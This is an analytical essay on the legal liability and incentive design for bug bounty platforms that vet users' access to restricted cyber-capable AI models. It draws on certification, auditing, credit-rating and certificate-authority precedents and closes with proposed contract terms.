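No published decision from 2025 or 2026 appears to hold an AI developer, or a company that vetted the developer's users, liable to the victim of a user's cyberattack. The best-known recent lawsuits are about chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue negligence claims against Character Technologies over her son's suicide. The ruling suggests judges will apply ordinary negligence rules to AI companies, but the person harmed was the user, so the judge did not have to decide whether a company is liable when a user commits a crime against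 a stranger.

California passed two relevant laws in 2025. Under AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that its own conduct did not cause it. A platform that only recommended Jonas may not have "used" the model, whereas a full broker might have. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not give hacking victims a right to sue.

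### Seals of approval

Certifiers have faced similar claims for decades, because they too earn money by vouching for something that strangers rely on. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (California Court of Appeal, 1969), a woman slipped on her kitchen floor in new shoes that had *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal. Hearst, the magazine's publisher, earned money from advertising the shoes and from the use of the seal. The woman claimed that Hearst had either not tested the shoes or tested them carelessly.

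The court allowed her to sue Hearst for negligent misrepresentation because Hearst had taken on a duty of ordinary care towards buyers by endorsing the shoes for profit. Hearst had promised only a replacement or refund under its seal, but the court ruled that this did not limit a claim for personal injury. It also rejected Hearst's defence that calling the shoes "good ones" was mere opinion, since Hearst had presented itself as an independent expert. A platform that advertises "trusted hackers" should expect a court to reject the same defence.

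But the court refused to hold Hearst liable without proof of carelessness, because a seal on a type of shoe is not a promise that every pair is sound. Like *Randi W.*, the decision established only that the claim could go ahead.

Later California judges read *Hanberry* narrowly. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal noted that *Hanberry* was the only reported decision in the state to hold a publisher liable for a product it had advertised, and dismissed a claim against a magazine that had not endorsed the product. The same court's decision in *Yanase v. Automobile Club of So. Cal* (1989) is closer to vetting people because it involved a crime. An attacker fatally shot a guest at a motel listed in a motoring club's guidebook. The claim failed because the guidebook contained nothing specific about the safety of the neighbourhood. A vague compliment in a hunter's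 profile might likewise not make a platform liable, but "no conduct concerns" is a specific claim about the risk in question.

### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse, or PIP, secretly filled breast implants with unapproved silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had approved PIP's quality system, as European law required before PIP could sell the implants. PIP collapsed in 2010 after inspectors discovered the fraud, and thousands of women sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland.

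One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, claimed €40,000 in the German courts, which asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, what a certifier had to do. In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test implants or read a manufacturer's business records. But a certifier that saw evidence of a problem had to take all necessary steps to meet its obligations. The court also found that certification existed to protect patients, and left each country to decide when a careless certifier must compensate them.

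In *VII ZR 151/18* (2020), Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, considered whether a certifier could be liable to people outside its contract. A health insurer wanted TÜV to repay about €50,000 for replacement operations on 26 women. The court held that the women had no rights under TÜV's contract with PIP, because PIP had bought certification to get its product onto the market, not to protect patients. But the women might still have a claim in tort, the law on civil wrongs outside contract, because Parliament had written the certification rules partly to protect them. The court sent the case back for a new hearing.

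The French cases took longer. According to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021), a commercial court found TÜV liable in 2013. An appeal court reversed that ruling, but France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned the reversal in 2018.

TÜV missed a simple warning sign. In 2004, PIP made about 20,000 implants but bought none of the approved gel, according to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023). TÜV's auditors had examined the purchasing department, and PIP had not falsified its records of approved gel. The court agreed that the lack of purchases was an obvious anomaly that called for an unannounced visit. PIP's staff hid the cheap gel only when they knew the auditors were coming, so a surprise visit would have exposed the fraud. The auditors could also have asked the supplier how much gel it had delivered.

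The court nevertheless quashed the part of the judgment on damages. The lower court had held TÜV responsible for implants sold since April 2001, but PIP's fraud began in late 2002, and the judges had faulted TÜV for missing the signs in November 2004. This suggests the date of each complaint would matter for a platform. If the second complaint about Jonas arrived after the attack, it could not make the earlier recommendation careless.

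On the same day, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023) dealt with the auditors from TÜV's French subsidiary. They had played down the problems they found and recommended that PIP keep its certificate, while growing steadily closer to the company. The court found the subsidiary liable for its own conduct. It also accepted that patients could claim for anxiety and that patients outside the EU could claim.

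TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) emphasises that the company was itself a victim of the fraud, as the French criminal courts had found. The civil judges evidently did not think this excused a missed warning. They sent the remaining questions to a court in Lyon, and no judgment from that court appears to be public. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) report in *Product Liability and Safety 2025* that the Cour de cassation confirmed in two further cases in 2024 that the certifier could be liable.

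In an earlier case, a French court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). That is modest for one person, but more than 8,500 parties faced TÜV in just one of the 2023 cases, and 8,000 awards of that size would total about €132 million.

The comparison with a platform has limits, because the certification rules came from public law and no statute yet requires anyone to vet the users of cyber models. A European court could therefore decide that a platform's duties come only from its contract. But the TÜV cases show that judges can expect a paid vetter to notice what is in the files it examines, even if someone is deceiving it.

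### Limits on exclusion clauses

The law limits how far a platform's terms can protect it, even against customers and AI developers who agreed to them. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract cannot cap damages for wilful injury. The ruling does not stop companies from capping damages for an ordinary breach of contract. A claim could therefore far exceed the cap if an employee had deliberately lied about Jonas, but probably not if nobody had read the file.

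European rules are often stricter, although they vary by country. In Germany, a company cannot exclude liability in advance for its own intentional wrongdoing, and its standard terms generally cannot exclude liability for gross negligence or for careless injury to a person. British law also forbids businesses to exclude liability for death or injury caused by negligence, and it requires many exclusions for other losses caused by negligence to be reasonable. French courts disregard liability caps in cases of gross negligence or intentional wrongdoing, and the French Civil Code strikes out any clause that deprives a party's essential obligation of its substance. If a French platform sold vetting but disclaimed all responsibility for it, the disclaimer might well be unenforceable.

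These protections often depend on which country's law governs the contract. A European developer that accepts a platform's choice of American law may give up some of them.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products even if nobody was careless. Unlike the 1985 directive it replaces, it explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A company cannot exclude this liability by contract or reduce it because a third party's act contributed to the harm.

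The directive still gives Jonas's victims little help against the platform, because vetting is a service and a poor recommendation is not a defective product. The directive might cover the platform if it sold the model under its own name, or if a flaw in its access software let a criminal in. The AI developer is a more natural defendant, but a claimant would have to show that the model was less safe than the public was entitled to expect. It is an open question whether a model is defective because it helped an approved user commit a crime.

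The directive also limits claims to individuals, so the hospital cannot use it. The patient could claim for brain damage, and perhaps for a medically recognised psychological injury. Individuals can claim for lost or corrupted data only if they did not use the data for professional purposes. Neither a leak of private records nor purely financial loss is enough on its own.

Victims can still bring ordinary negligence claims alongside the directive. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-21.179* (2023) confirmed that the old directive allowed such claims if the fault was distinct from the product's lack of safety. A platform's failure to read a complaint would presumably meet that condition. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases but abandoned it in 2025. National law will therefore decide most claims against a platform in Europe.

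## Learning from other businesses paid to vet

A lawsuit over careless vetting can take a decade, as the TÜV cases did, and most victims of a cyberattack would have no claim anyway. So anyone relying on a bug bounty platform also needs to know what keeps vetters careful day to day. Researchers have measured this in several other businesses that are paid to check someone for people who must trust the result.

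None of these businesses has quite the same arrangement as a platform, and the most important difference is who pays.

| Vetter | Who or what it checks | Who pays it | Who relies on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution auditor in Gujarat | Factory | The factory | State regulator |
| Garage testing emissions in New York | Car | The car's owner | State government |
| Bond rating agency | Borrower | Investors until the early 1970s, then the borrower | Investors |
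| Website certifier | Website's owner | The owner | Browser makers and users |
| Bug bounty platform as access broker | Hunter | Customers, sometimes through a fee on the hunter's bounties; possibly the AI developer | AI developer |

Hunters do not pay the platform, so they cannot threaten to withhold payment if it refuses them. But a platform that takes a fee on bounties still has an incentive to vet them leniently. A flat fee from the AI developer would weaken this incentive, whereas a fee for each approval would strengthen it.

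### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required certain heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollution. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. The rules looked strict on paper, since auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for false reports and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

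Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to study all 473 eligible plants in the regions around two large cities. For 2009 and 2010, they randomly placed 233 plants under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. Random assignment: the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient auditor or dismiss one who reported bad news.
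2. Fixed pay from a central pool: auditors received about $900 per plant from a fund raised for the study, whatever they reported. Plants under the old system paid about $480 on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about $800.
3. Repeat checks: engineers from independent colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again without warning, typically ten days later.
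4. Pay for accuracy, in the second year only: the most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. They found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed the plant to be within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the limit, most of them only just, while the colleges found 59% above it.

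The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come from choosing more honest auditors. Pollution also fell, mainly at the dirtiest plants, presumably because their managers expected the regulator to find out.

The trial cannot show which part mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Indirect evidence suggests that accuracy pay and rechecks both helped. Reported pollution had been falling during the first year but jumped when accuracy pay began. Auditors whose work had recently been rechecked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised someone might check there too. Higher pay alone is a poor explanation, because auditors received about $420 more per plant under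 the new system, while taking the measurements cost about $520 more than inventing them.

Duflo and colleagues support random assignment and fixed pay only with reasoning, but it is persuasive. Without repeat checks, a plant could secretly pay its auditor to lie. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors could still win business by being known as lenient. And if the fee did not cover the cost of an audit, even a randomly assigned auditor would have a reason to skip the work.

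Fixed pay and repeat checks would work well for a bug bounty platform. The AI developer could pay the platform a set price for each hunter it reviews, whether or not it approves them, and have someone else repeat a sample of the reviews. Random assignment would work badly, because the platform where a hunter has worked holds files useful for reviewing them, and a randomly chosen rival would have none.

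Accuracy would also be harder to measure, because an engineer can retest a chimney ten days later but nobody can test whether a hunter will commit a crime next year. A repeat check could establish only whether the platform had read the file and reached a reasonable judgment, though the developer would still learn a good deal more than it would otherwise know.

### Emissions tests and competition

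In New York State, licensed private garages test cars' emissions. During the period studied, the state fixed the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages earned little from the test itself. They could earn far more from servicing and repairs, on which a typical owner might spend more than $2,000 a year. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

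In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. After accounting for each car's model, age and mileage and the area it was tested in, they found that each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised the chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars failed, this means each rival led a garage to pass roughly one in every hundred cars that it should have failed. The effect of the first rival was about three times as large.

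The study was observational, so garages with many neighbours could differ from isolated ones in ways the data missed. But several details point to deliberate leniency. Workshops that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when rivals were nearby. The effect was clear in older cars, whose tests were easier to manipulate, and close to zero in newer ones. New garages responded most strongly to competition, presumably because they had few regular customers and could not attract more by cutting the price.

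In 2010 state officials also carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, including at least one at every garage, and revoked 66 licences. Some garages were evidently still lenient despite regular inspection.

A platform resembles these garages if it earns little from approving a hunter but more from the hunter's later bounties. Competition between platforms is the greater worry. If an AI developer accepted approvals from five platforms, a hunter refused by one could try the next, and all five would know this. A new platform with few hunters would gain the most from approving doubtful applicants, just as the new garages responded most to rivals.

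Changing platforms is harder than changing garages, though, because a hunter leaves behind a reputation that took years to build. Bennett and colleagues found no extra leniency towards owners of luxury cars, who were less likely to switch garages. Platforms might likewise feel little pressure to be lenient with most established hunters and more pressure to be lenient with newcomers, whom they also know least about.

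### Bond ratings and who pays

A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and a rating agency grades how likely the borrower is to repay it. Agencies used to sell their ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging borrowers instead, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, both agencies rated the same bonds, but borrowers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P.

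Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while only Moody's charged borrowers, and the gap disappeared when S&P started charging them too. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which saved a borrower about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

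A higher rating can also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies paid by borrowers became better and faster at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. The proposed reason is that borrowers share more information with an agency they have a contract with. If so, S&P may have raised some ratings because it had learned something good about the borrower. A bug bounty platform may similarly know its hunters well because it earns money from their work, and a fully independent vetter would lack that knowledge.

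Better information is a less convincing explanation for the newer evidence. In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana (2025) studied company loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's rating falls below set levels. Under one $2.25 billion Disney loan, a downgrade from A+ to A cost the company nothing, but a further downgrade to A− could cost about $225,000 a year. An impartial agency would ignore that difference. But when the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much a figure typically varies), the agencies' chance of downgrading the borrower in any quarter was 0.67 percentage points lower, a drop of about 25%.

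The effect was strongest for the agencies' most profitable clients. It also appeared when commodity prices collapsed and the affected borrowers could hardly hide the bad news. The banks that made the loans seem to have understood the problem, because they charged more interest where the agency's conflict was greater, but investors who bought the loans later mostly did not. The strangers a dishonest hunter might attack are in an even worse position, since they could not charge more for the risk even if they knew about it.

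These distortions look smaller than the one in Gujarat, where almost a third of readings were false. One likely reason is that a default is public and embarrasses the agency that gave a good rating, whereas hardly anyone rechecked the pollution readings. Misuse of a restricted model falls somewhere in between, because a large attack would become public but the name of the company that vouched for the attacker usually would not.

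### What higher liability did to rating agencies

Many people blamed inflated ratings for contributing to the 2008 financial crisis, and in July 2010 the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which made rating agencies easier to sue. Until then, agencies had often persuaded courts to treat ratings as opinions protected by free speech. Investors had to show that an agency knew its rating was false or did not care whether it was accurate, but under the Act they could instead show that it had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate properly. The Act also made it easier for the financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, to penalise agencies.

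After the Dodd-Frank Act, credit rating agencies apparently became stricter without their ratings becoming more informative. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, by Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, examined 26,625 corporate bond ratings from January 2006 to May 2012. For a company with the same finances, the odds of a "speculative" rating, the riskier half of the scale, were 1.19 times as high after the Act. The odds of a false warning, meaning a speculative rating on a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. Investors also reacted less to downgrades, which were followed by an average fall in the bond's price of 1.02% before the Act and 0.65% after it.

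Dimitrov and colleagues attribute this to one-sided penalties. Investors may sue an agency if a highly rated borrower defaults, but nobody sues if a low-rated borrower repays. An agency can therefore protect itself either by investigating more thoroughly or by lowering its ratings, and lowering them is cheaper.

A platform would have the same choice if it could be sued over bad approvals but never over unfair refusals. It could refuse every doubtful hunter instead of paying someone to read their files, as the approval test also predicted for a platform with very high exposure. The AI developer could then learn very little about a hunter from a refusal.

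Excessive caution also hurts the people being vetted. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that companies with low ratings cut borrowing and investment after the Act, compared with similar unrated companies. Among hunters, excessive caution would probably hurt newcomers and people with unusual records, including many who had done nothing wrong.

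A vetter can also respond to liability by withdrawing. Another part of the Act made agencies liable as experts for ratings included in the official documents for new securities. The agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings, the market for securities backed by assets such as mortgages froze, and the regulator suspended the rule for that market. A platform asked to accept unlimited liability might likewise decline to broker access.

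The case against relying on liability is strong but not conclusive. Average ratings improved slightly after the Act as the economy recovered. They were lower only relative to what companies' finances would have predicted, so the result depends on that prediction. The Act also affected all the agencies at once, so there was no unaffected agency to compare them with. A year is a short time to wait before calling a warning false, since most speculative bonds survive that long, although the result held when the researchers allowed two years. The effects were larger in industries where Moody's and S&P had less competition and so more to lose from a damaged reputation, which supports the researchers' explanation.

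Herpfer and Maturana found that rating agencies spared clients for whom a downgrade would be costly throughout 2001 to 2016, and they found no sign of improvement after Moody's and S&P settled government lawsuits over the financial crisis. Ratings could still have become stricter overall, because an agency could lower most borrowers' ratings a little and still favour its best clients. A platform under heavy liability could similarly refuse more newcomers while still approving the hunters who earn it the most.

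### Companies that certify websites

The closest parallel to an access broker is a certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites. When someone visits a bank's website, their browser looks for a digital certificate showing that the site belongs to the bank's web address. The bank buys this certificate from an authority. A criminal with a false certificate can impersonate the bank, and the visitors who lose money will probably never have heard of the authority that issued it.

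Google, Apple, Mozilla and other browser makers decide which certificate authorities to trust. Google can drop an authority without first proving anything in court, and Chrome then stops accepting that authority's certificates. Browser makers have used this power several times, with very different delays. An AI developer would have much the same power over a platform's approvals.

| Authority | What failed | Time from public warning to removal | Existing certificates |
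|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Hackers issued false certificates | About a week | Rejected at once |
| Symantec, 2017–2018 | Partners issued certificates without enough oversight | About 21 months | Rejected in stages |
| Entrust, 2024 | Repeated rule breaches and slow corrections | About six months | Accepted until they expired |

### DigiNotar

In June 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority whose customers included the Dutch government. According to SecurityWeek, they controlled all eight of its certificate servers and altered the logs to hide their activity. *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch government* (2012), a summary of the official investigation, counts 531 false certificates. One of them let attackers impersonate Google to users in Iran, which affected 298,140 internet addresses.

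DigiNotar knew about the break-in for at least a month before the public did. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticises the company for not promptly telling its customers or the authorities. The public learned of the false Google certificate on August 29, after researchers discovered the attack on Gmail users. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reports that browser makers moved to reject all of DigiNotar's certificates in early September, once it became clear that hundreds were false. The company went bankrupt that month.

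The break-in happened because of poor security rather than lenient vetting, so it had little to do with who paid DigiNotar. Payment may have had more to do with DigiNotar's silence, since no company wants to tell its customers that its product is worthless. A platform could fail in a similar way if a criminal took over an employee's account and approved himself. The developer could cut the platform off within the hour, but only if it knew about the breach. The browser makers acted within days of learning about DigiNotar, but by then the hackers had had more than two months.

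### Symantec

Symantec, a much larger authority, also sold certificates under well-known names such as VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust. Böck's *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates* (2017) reports that in January 2017 Symantec was found to have issued certificates for web addresses whose owners had not requested them. Google investigated and concluded that Symantec had improperly issued at least 30,000 certificates, according to CircleID's *Google to distrust Symantec issued certificates amid misuse* (2017). Symantec strongly objected. CIO Dive reports that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without supervising them properly.

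Google could not safely drop Symantec all at once, because Chrome would have rejected large numbers of websites whose owners had done nothing wrong. The first proposal, in March, would have gradually reduced the maximum age of the Symantec certificates that Chrome accepted from 33 months to nine (Fordham University, *Google slaps Symantec for sloppy certs, slow show of SNAFUs*, 2017). According to The SSL Store (2017), which sells certificates, the companies agreed in July on a plan for complete removal, and Symantec later sold its certificate business to a rival, DigiCert.

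According to gHacks' timeline, Chrome 66 would reject Symantec's older certificates in spring 2018, and Chrome 70 would reject the rest. Chrome 70 came out that October. The long notice did not reach everyone. Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (April 2018) still warned website owners that their sites would stop working if they did not replace their certificates.

Symantec's size thus protected it for well over a year. A platform that had approved 10,000 hunters would have similar protection, because cutting it off would interrupt honest hunters' work and tests that customers had already paid for. A platform could also take the same risk with unsupervised partners, for instance by hiring local firms to vet hunters in countries where it has no staff.

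An AI developer would have one advantage over Google if every hunter had their own account, because it could keep access open for the hunters it was sure about and review the others one at a time. Google had no practical way to recheck every Symantec customer itself.

### Entrust

Browser makers dropped Entrust without waiting for a disaster. In May 2024 Mozilla published a list of Entrust's failures, and in June Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates. Keyfactor's *Google's Distrust in Entrust* quotes Google's complaint of "compliance failures, unmet improvement commitments" and a lack of measurable progress.

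*The Entrust distrust* (Nelson and Rowley, 2024) says that an authority that issues a faulty certificate is supposed to revoke it and explain what happened. Sectigo's *Google to distrust Entrust SSL/TLS certificates* (2024) reports that Entrust's revocations were extremely late. Nelson and Rowley wrote for DigiCert, which competes with Entrust, as does Sectigo, so both companies stood to gain from Entrust's removal. But the complaint is plausible, because revoking a certificate inconveniences the customer who paid for it, and delay puts that customer's interests ahead of the public's. A platform might be equally slow to suspend a hunter halfway through a lucrative test.

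Entrust's removal was gentler than Symantec's. According to *Google cuts ties with Entrust in Chrome over trust issues* (2024), Chrome would reject only Entrust certificates issued after October 31. Google later moved the date to November 11, and Apple and Mozilla chose dates later that month. Website owners could therefore wait until their certificates came up for renewal to switch to another authority.

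This approach worked because certificates lasted at most about 13 months. If a platform's approvals also expired after a year, an AI developer could refuse new ones and let the old ones run out. But that would be a poor choice if the platform had been ignoring complaints for two years, because the dangerous hunters would be among those who already had access.

### Differences between browser makers and AI developers

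AI developers would find it harder than browser makers to punish a careless vetter, partly because some platforms also buy the developers' models and host their bounty programs.

The threat of being dropped would also be weaker for a bounty platform than for a certificate authority. A website needs a certificate that works in every major browser, so losing Chrome alone can ruin an authority's certificate business. A platform dropped by one AI developer could still approve hunters for another, and it would keep its ordinary bounty business. Developers could strengthen the threat by telling one another when they drop a platform and why.

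Outsiders can also find a false certificate more easily than a bad approval. Certificate authorities now record the certificates they issue in public logs, where website owners and researchers can search for any that should not have been issued. Approvals for restricted models are private, and publishing hunters' names would help criminals choose whose account to steal. Without another way to check the platform's approvals, a developer would have to rely on the platform to report its own mistakes, as browser makers had to rely on DigiNotar.

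## Writing a contract that rewards careful vetting

An AI developer can write a contract that pays a platform for careful work and penalizes it for carelessness, so the developer doesn't have to rely on the platform to report its own mistakes. In the worked example, the platform approved hunters who were too risky and skipped a $500 check that would have prevented $5,000 of expected harm. A penalty large enough to stop the risky approvals does little to make the platform run the check, so the contract has to address the two problems separately.

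Banks and insurers have long delegated similar decisions, so their rules are a useful guide. OpenAI has also published terms that make approved organisations responsible for the people they give access to.

### What a bond would change

In the example, a $400 gain and a $100,000 exposure gave the platform a cutoff of 0.4%, twice the right level. Suppose the platform also posts a $200,000 bond, which it loses if someone traces a hunter's misuse to the platform. The chance of tracing is 50%, so its exposure rises to 0.5 × ($50,000 + $150,000 + $200,000), or $200,000. Its cutoff falls to $400 / $200,000, or 0.2%, which is the right level.

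Better tracing would do the same without a bond. If someone traced every misuse to the platform, its exposure would be 1 × ($50,000 + $150,000), again $200,000. Using both remedies at full strength would make the platform too strict.

| Terms | Platform's exposure | Platform's cutoff (right level: 0.2%) | What the $500 check saves the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $100,000 | 0.4% | $100 |
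| $200,000 bond | $200,000 | 0.2% | $200 |
| Every misuse traced | $200,000 | 0.2% | $200 |
| Bond and every misuse traced | $400,000 | 0.1% | $400 |

The last column shows why the developer has to specify the checks and pay for them. The check is worth $5,000 to all parties combined, but even in the strictest case it saves the platform less than it costs.

A bond can also do harm if the developer misjudges what the platform earns. The platform with the 5% fee was already too strict, and the same bond would halve its cutoff to 0.05%. So the developer needs at least a rough estimate of the platform's gain before asking for a bond.

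The bond should also cover every incident, which the contract can ensure by making the platform refill it after each loss. Otherwise, a platform with 1,000 hunters will probably lose the bond anyway and has little reason to worry about one more incident.

### Who makes the final decision

The developer can approve or reject each hunter itself, or let the platform decide within written limits. Insurers sometimes delegate in this second way, letting an outside firm, called a managing general agent, accept or reject customers on their behalf. The agent usually earns a commission on the premiums while the insurer pays the claims, so the agent can profit from customers the insurer would rather not have.

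The NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, lists the minimum terms for these contracts in its *Managing General Agents Act* (2002), a model law that states can adopt. The Maine Legislature's *Required contract provisions* put a similar list into state law. The Maryland Insurance Administration has a checklist for reviewing the contracts.

Under the model law, the contract must state how much business the agent may write in a year, which types of risk and territories it may cover, the largest liability it may accept and what it must exclude. The agent may not appoint another managing general agent beneath it. A platform's contract could similarly limit the number of hunters, the models and the countries, and require the platform to refer any hunter with a conduct complaint against them to the developer. Symantec let other firms do the vetting for its certificates, and the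 contract should forbid the platform to do the same.

Written limits do not correct the platform's cutoff for hunters who fall within those limits. For models that write exploits, the developer would do better to make each decision itself, at least until it has a few years of results. This fails if the developer's staff approve every hunter without reading their files.

To guard against that kind of drift, the model law requires insurers to review their books each quarter to see whether an ordinary agent has taken on enough work to count as a managing general agent. If one has, the insurer must notify the regulator, and both firms have 30 days to comply with the stricter rules. A developer could likewise count how many recommendations its staff examined each quarter and how many they rejected. A low rejection rate might only mean that the platform vets well, but if staff opened few of the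 files, the developer should hire more reviewers or apply the terms for a full broker.

### Responsibility when one firm relies on another

Banks must identify their customers to make money laundering harder. The US rule in eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks* lets a bank rely on another institution's checks of a shared customer under three conditions. The reliance must be reasonable. The other institution must have its own anti-money-laundering duties and a federal regulator. It must also sign a contract requiring it to certify every year that it has put its anti-money-laundering program in place and will carry out the specified checks.

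When the US Treasury issued the rule with the bank regulators in 2003, it explained that a bank meeting these conditions would not be responsible for the other institution's failures. But a bank that uses an agent, such as a car dealer who checks a borrower's identity, remains responsible for the agent's work. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for US bank examiners, keeps the same distinction.

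Britain does not let banks avoid liability this way. Under regulation 39 of *The Money Laundering, Terrorist Financing and Transfer of Funds* regulations (2017), a firm may rely on another regulated firm's checks but "remains liable for any failure to apply such measures". The same applies if it uses an agent or outsources the work. The firm must obtain the customer's information immediately and be able to get copies of the supporting documents as soon as it asks. The UK tax authority's guidance for its inspectors, *Reliance arrangements*, also says that the business stays liable.

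A bug bounty platform is more like the car dealer than the second bank, because no regulator inspects how it vets hunters. The American exception is therefore a poor reason to excuse a developer that relied on a platform. The British rule is a better model, and its document requirement is as useful as its rule on liability. A developer needs to see the file, not just the word "suitable", to judge whether anyone read the complaints.

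A bank cannot rewrite the banking rules to suit itself because they are public law, but an AI developer has more freedom in writing its contract with a platform. The developer could let the platform make every decision, require it to cover every claim and then blame it after an attack. The developer would then have little reason to supervise the platform, and the contract would look strict to anyone who read only the platform's obligations.

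In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, a paper on people and firms that cannot pay for the harm they do, Shavell (1986) supports making other parties liable too if they have assets at stake and can control the risk. An AI developer meets both conditions, since it may be worth far more than the platform, and it chooses how capable a model to offer and can cut off access. The contract should therefore make the developer responsible for choosing the platform, paying for the checks, reading the files and monitoring use. An outsider should be suspicious of an arrangement that gives the developer no duties.

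### Required checks

"Appropriate vetting" is too vague to enforce. The contract should name each check and the evidence the platform must keep. For a model that writes exploits, a sensible list would be:

- confirmation of the hunter's identity and of their control over the platform account
- every complaint about the hunter's conduct, including those the platform dismissed
- references from two customers whose systems the hunter has tested
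- any current permission to test, with its scope and end date
- a background check, where the law allows one

The platform should also record how it dealt with anything doubtful. US banks must do this when they find a substantive discrepancy in a customer's identity, and must keep the record for five years, according to eCFR. In Mara's case, the record would show whether someone had looked into the March complaint or simply closed it.

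If the contract lists the checks the platform must run, the platform gains nothing from running others. Criminals may also learn the list and prepare for it. The developer should be able to change the list at short notice, as long as it pays for any extra work.

### Paying for checks

Companies often make the supplier pay for background checks. Bugcrowd requires its service providers to pay for any extra checks that it or its customers demand. A platform under those terms would have a reason to do as few checks as the contract allowed. It might also reject hunters rather than check them, since a $500 check costs more than the $400 it gains from an approval.

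The developer should pay instead, and pay the same amount whatever the result. Suppose it pays $600 for each completed review, which covers the $500 cost and a small profit. The payment does not affect the platform's cutoff, because the platform receives it for a refusal too. But if the developer paid the $600 only for approvals, the platform's gain would rise from $400 to $1,000. With the original exposure of $100,000, its cutoff would be 1%, five times the right level.

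The platform could still abuse payment per review. It could submit hundreds of clearly unqualified applicants to collect the fee, so the contract should limit paid reviews to hunters who meet a minimum standard. It could also take the $600 without doing the work. In the Gujarat trial, where fixed pay went with more honest audits, auditors also faced surprise rechecks.

If someone rechecks one file in ten, a platform that skips a $500 check gets away with it nine times out of ten. To deter this, the platform must expect to lose more than $5,000 when a recheck catches it. A charge of $6,000, which is the $600 fee divided by the one-in-ten chance of a recheck, would be enough. On average, the platform would pay back the fees for reviews it did not carry out properly.

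That justification matters because American and English courts may refuse to enforce a fixed charge that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects. It also keeps the total reasonable, since a platform that botched every one of 1,000 reviews would expect to repay about $600,000, all of its fees. In Texas, *28 Tex. Admin. Code § 19.1204* sets a similar ceiling in insurance by requiring certain contracts to state that the agent need not return more than its total commission.

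The charge has a large advantage over a bond that depends on a crime, because the developer can find a missing reference in the first month but might wait years for a traceable misuse.

### Logs and incident notice

In the example, good logs correct the platform's cutoff without a bond, so the developer should insist on them before negotiating over money. Each hunter needs a separate login, and the developer should store the logs itself.

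OpenAI's published *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, which it wrote before renaming the program Daybreak, already requires organisations that use its restricted models to report unauthorised use. They must notify OpenAI immediately if they know of or reasonably suspect such use, which includes use for an unapproved purpose. The addendum applies to API keys and to the organisation and user identifiers that OpenAI has approved.

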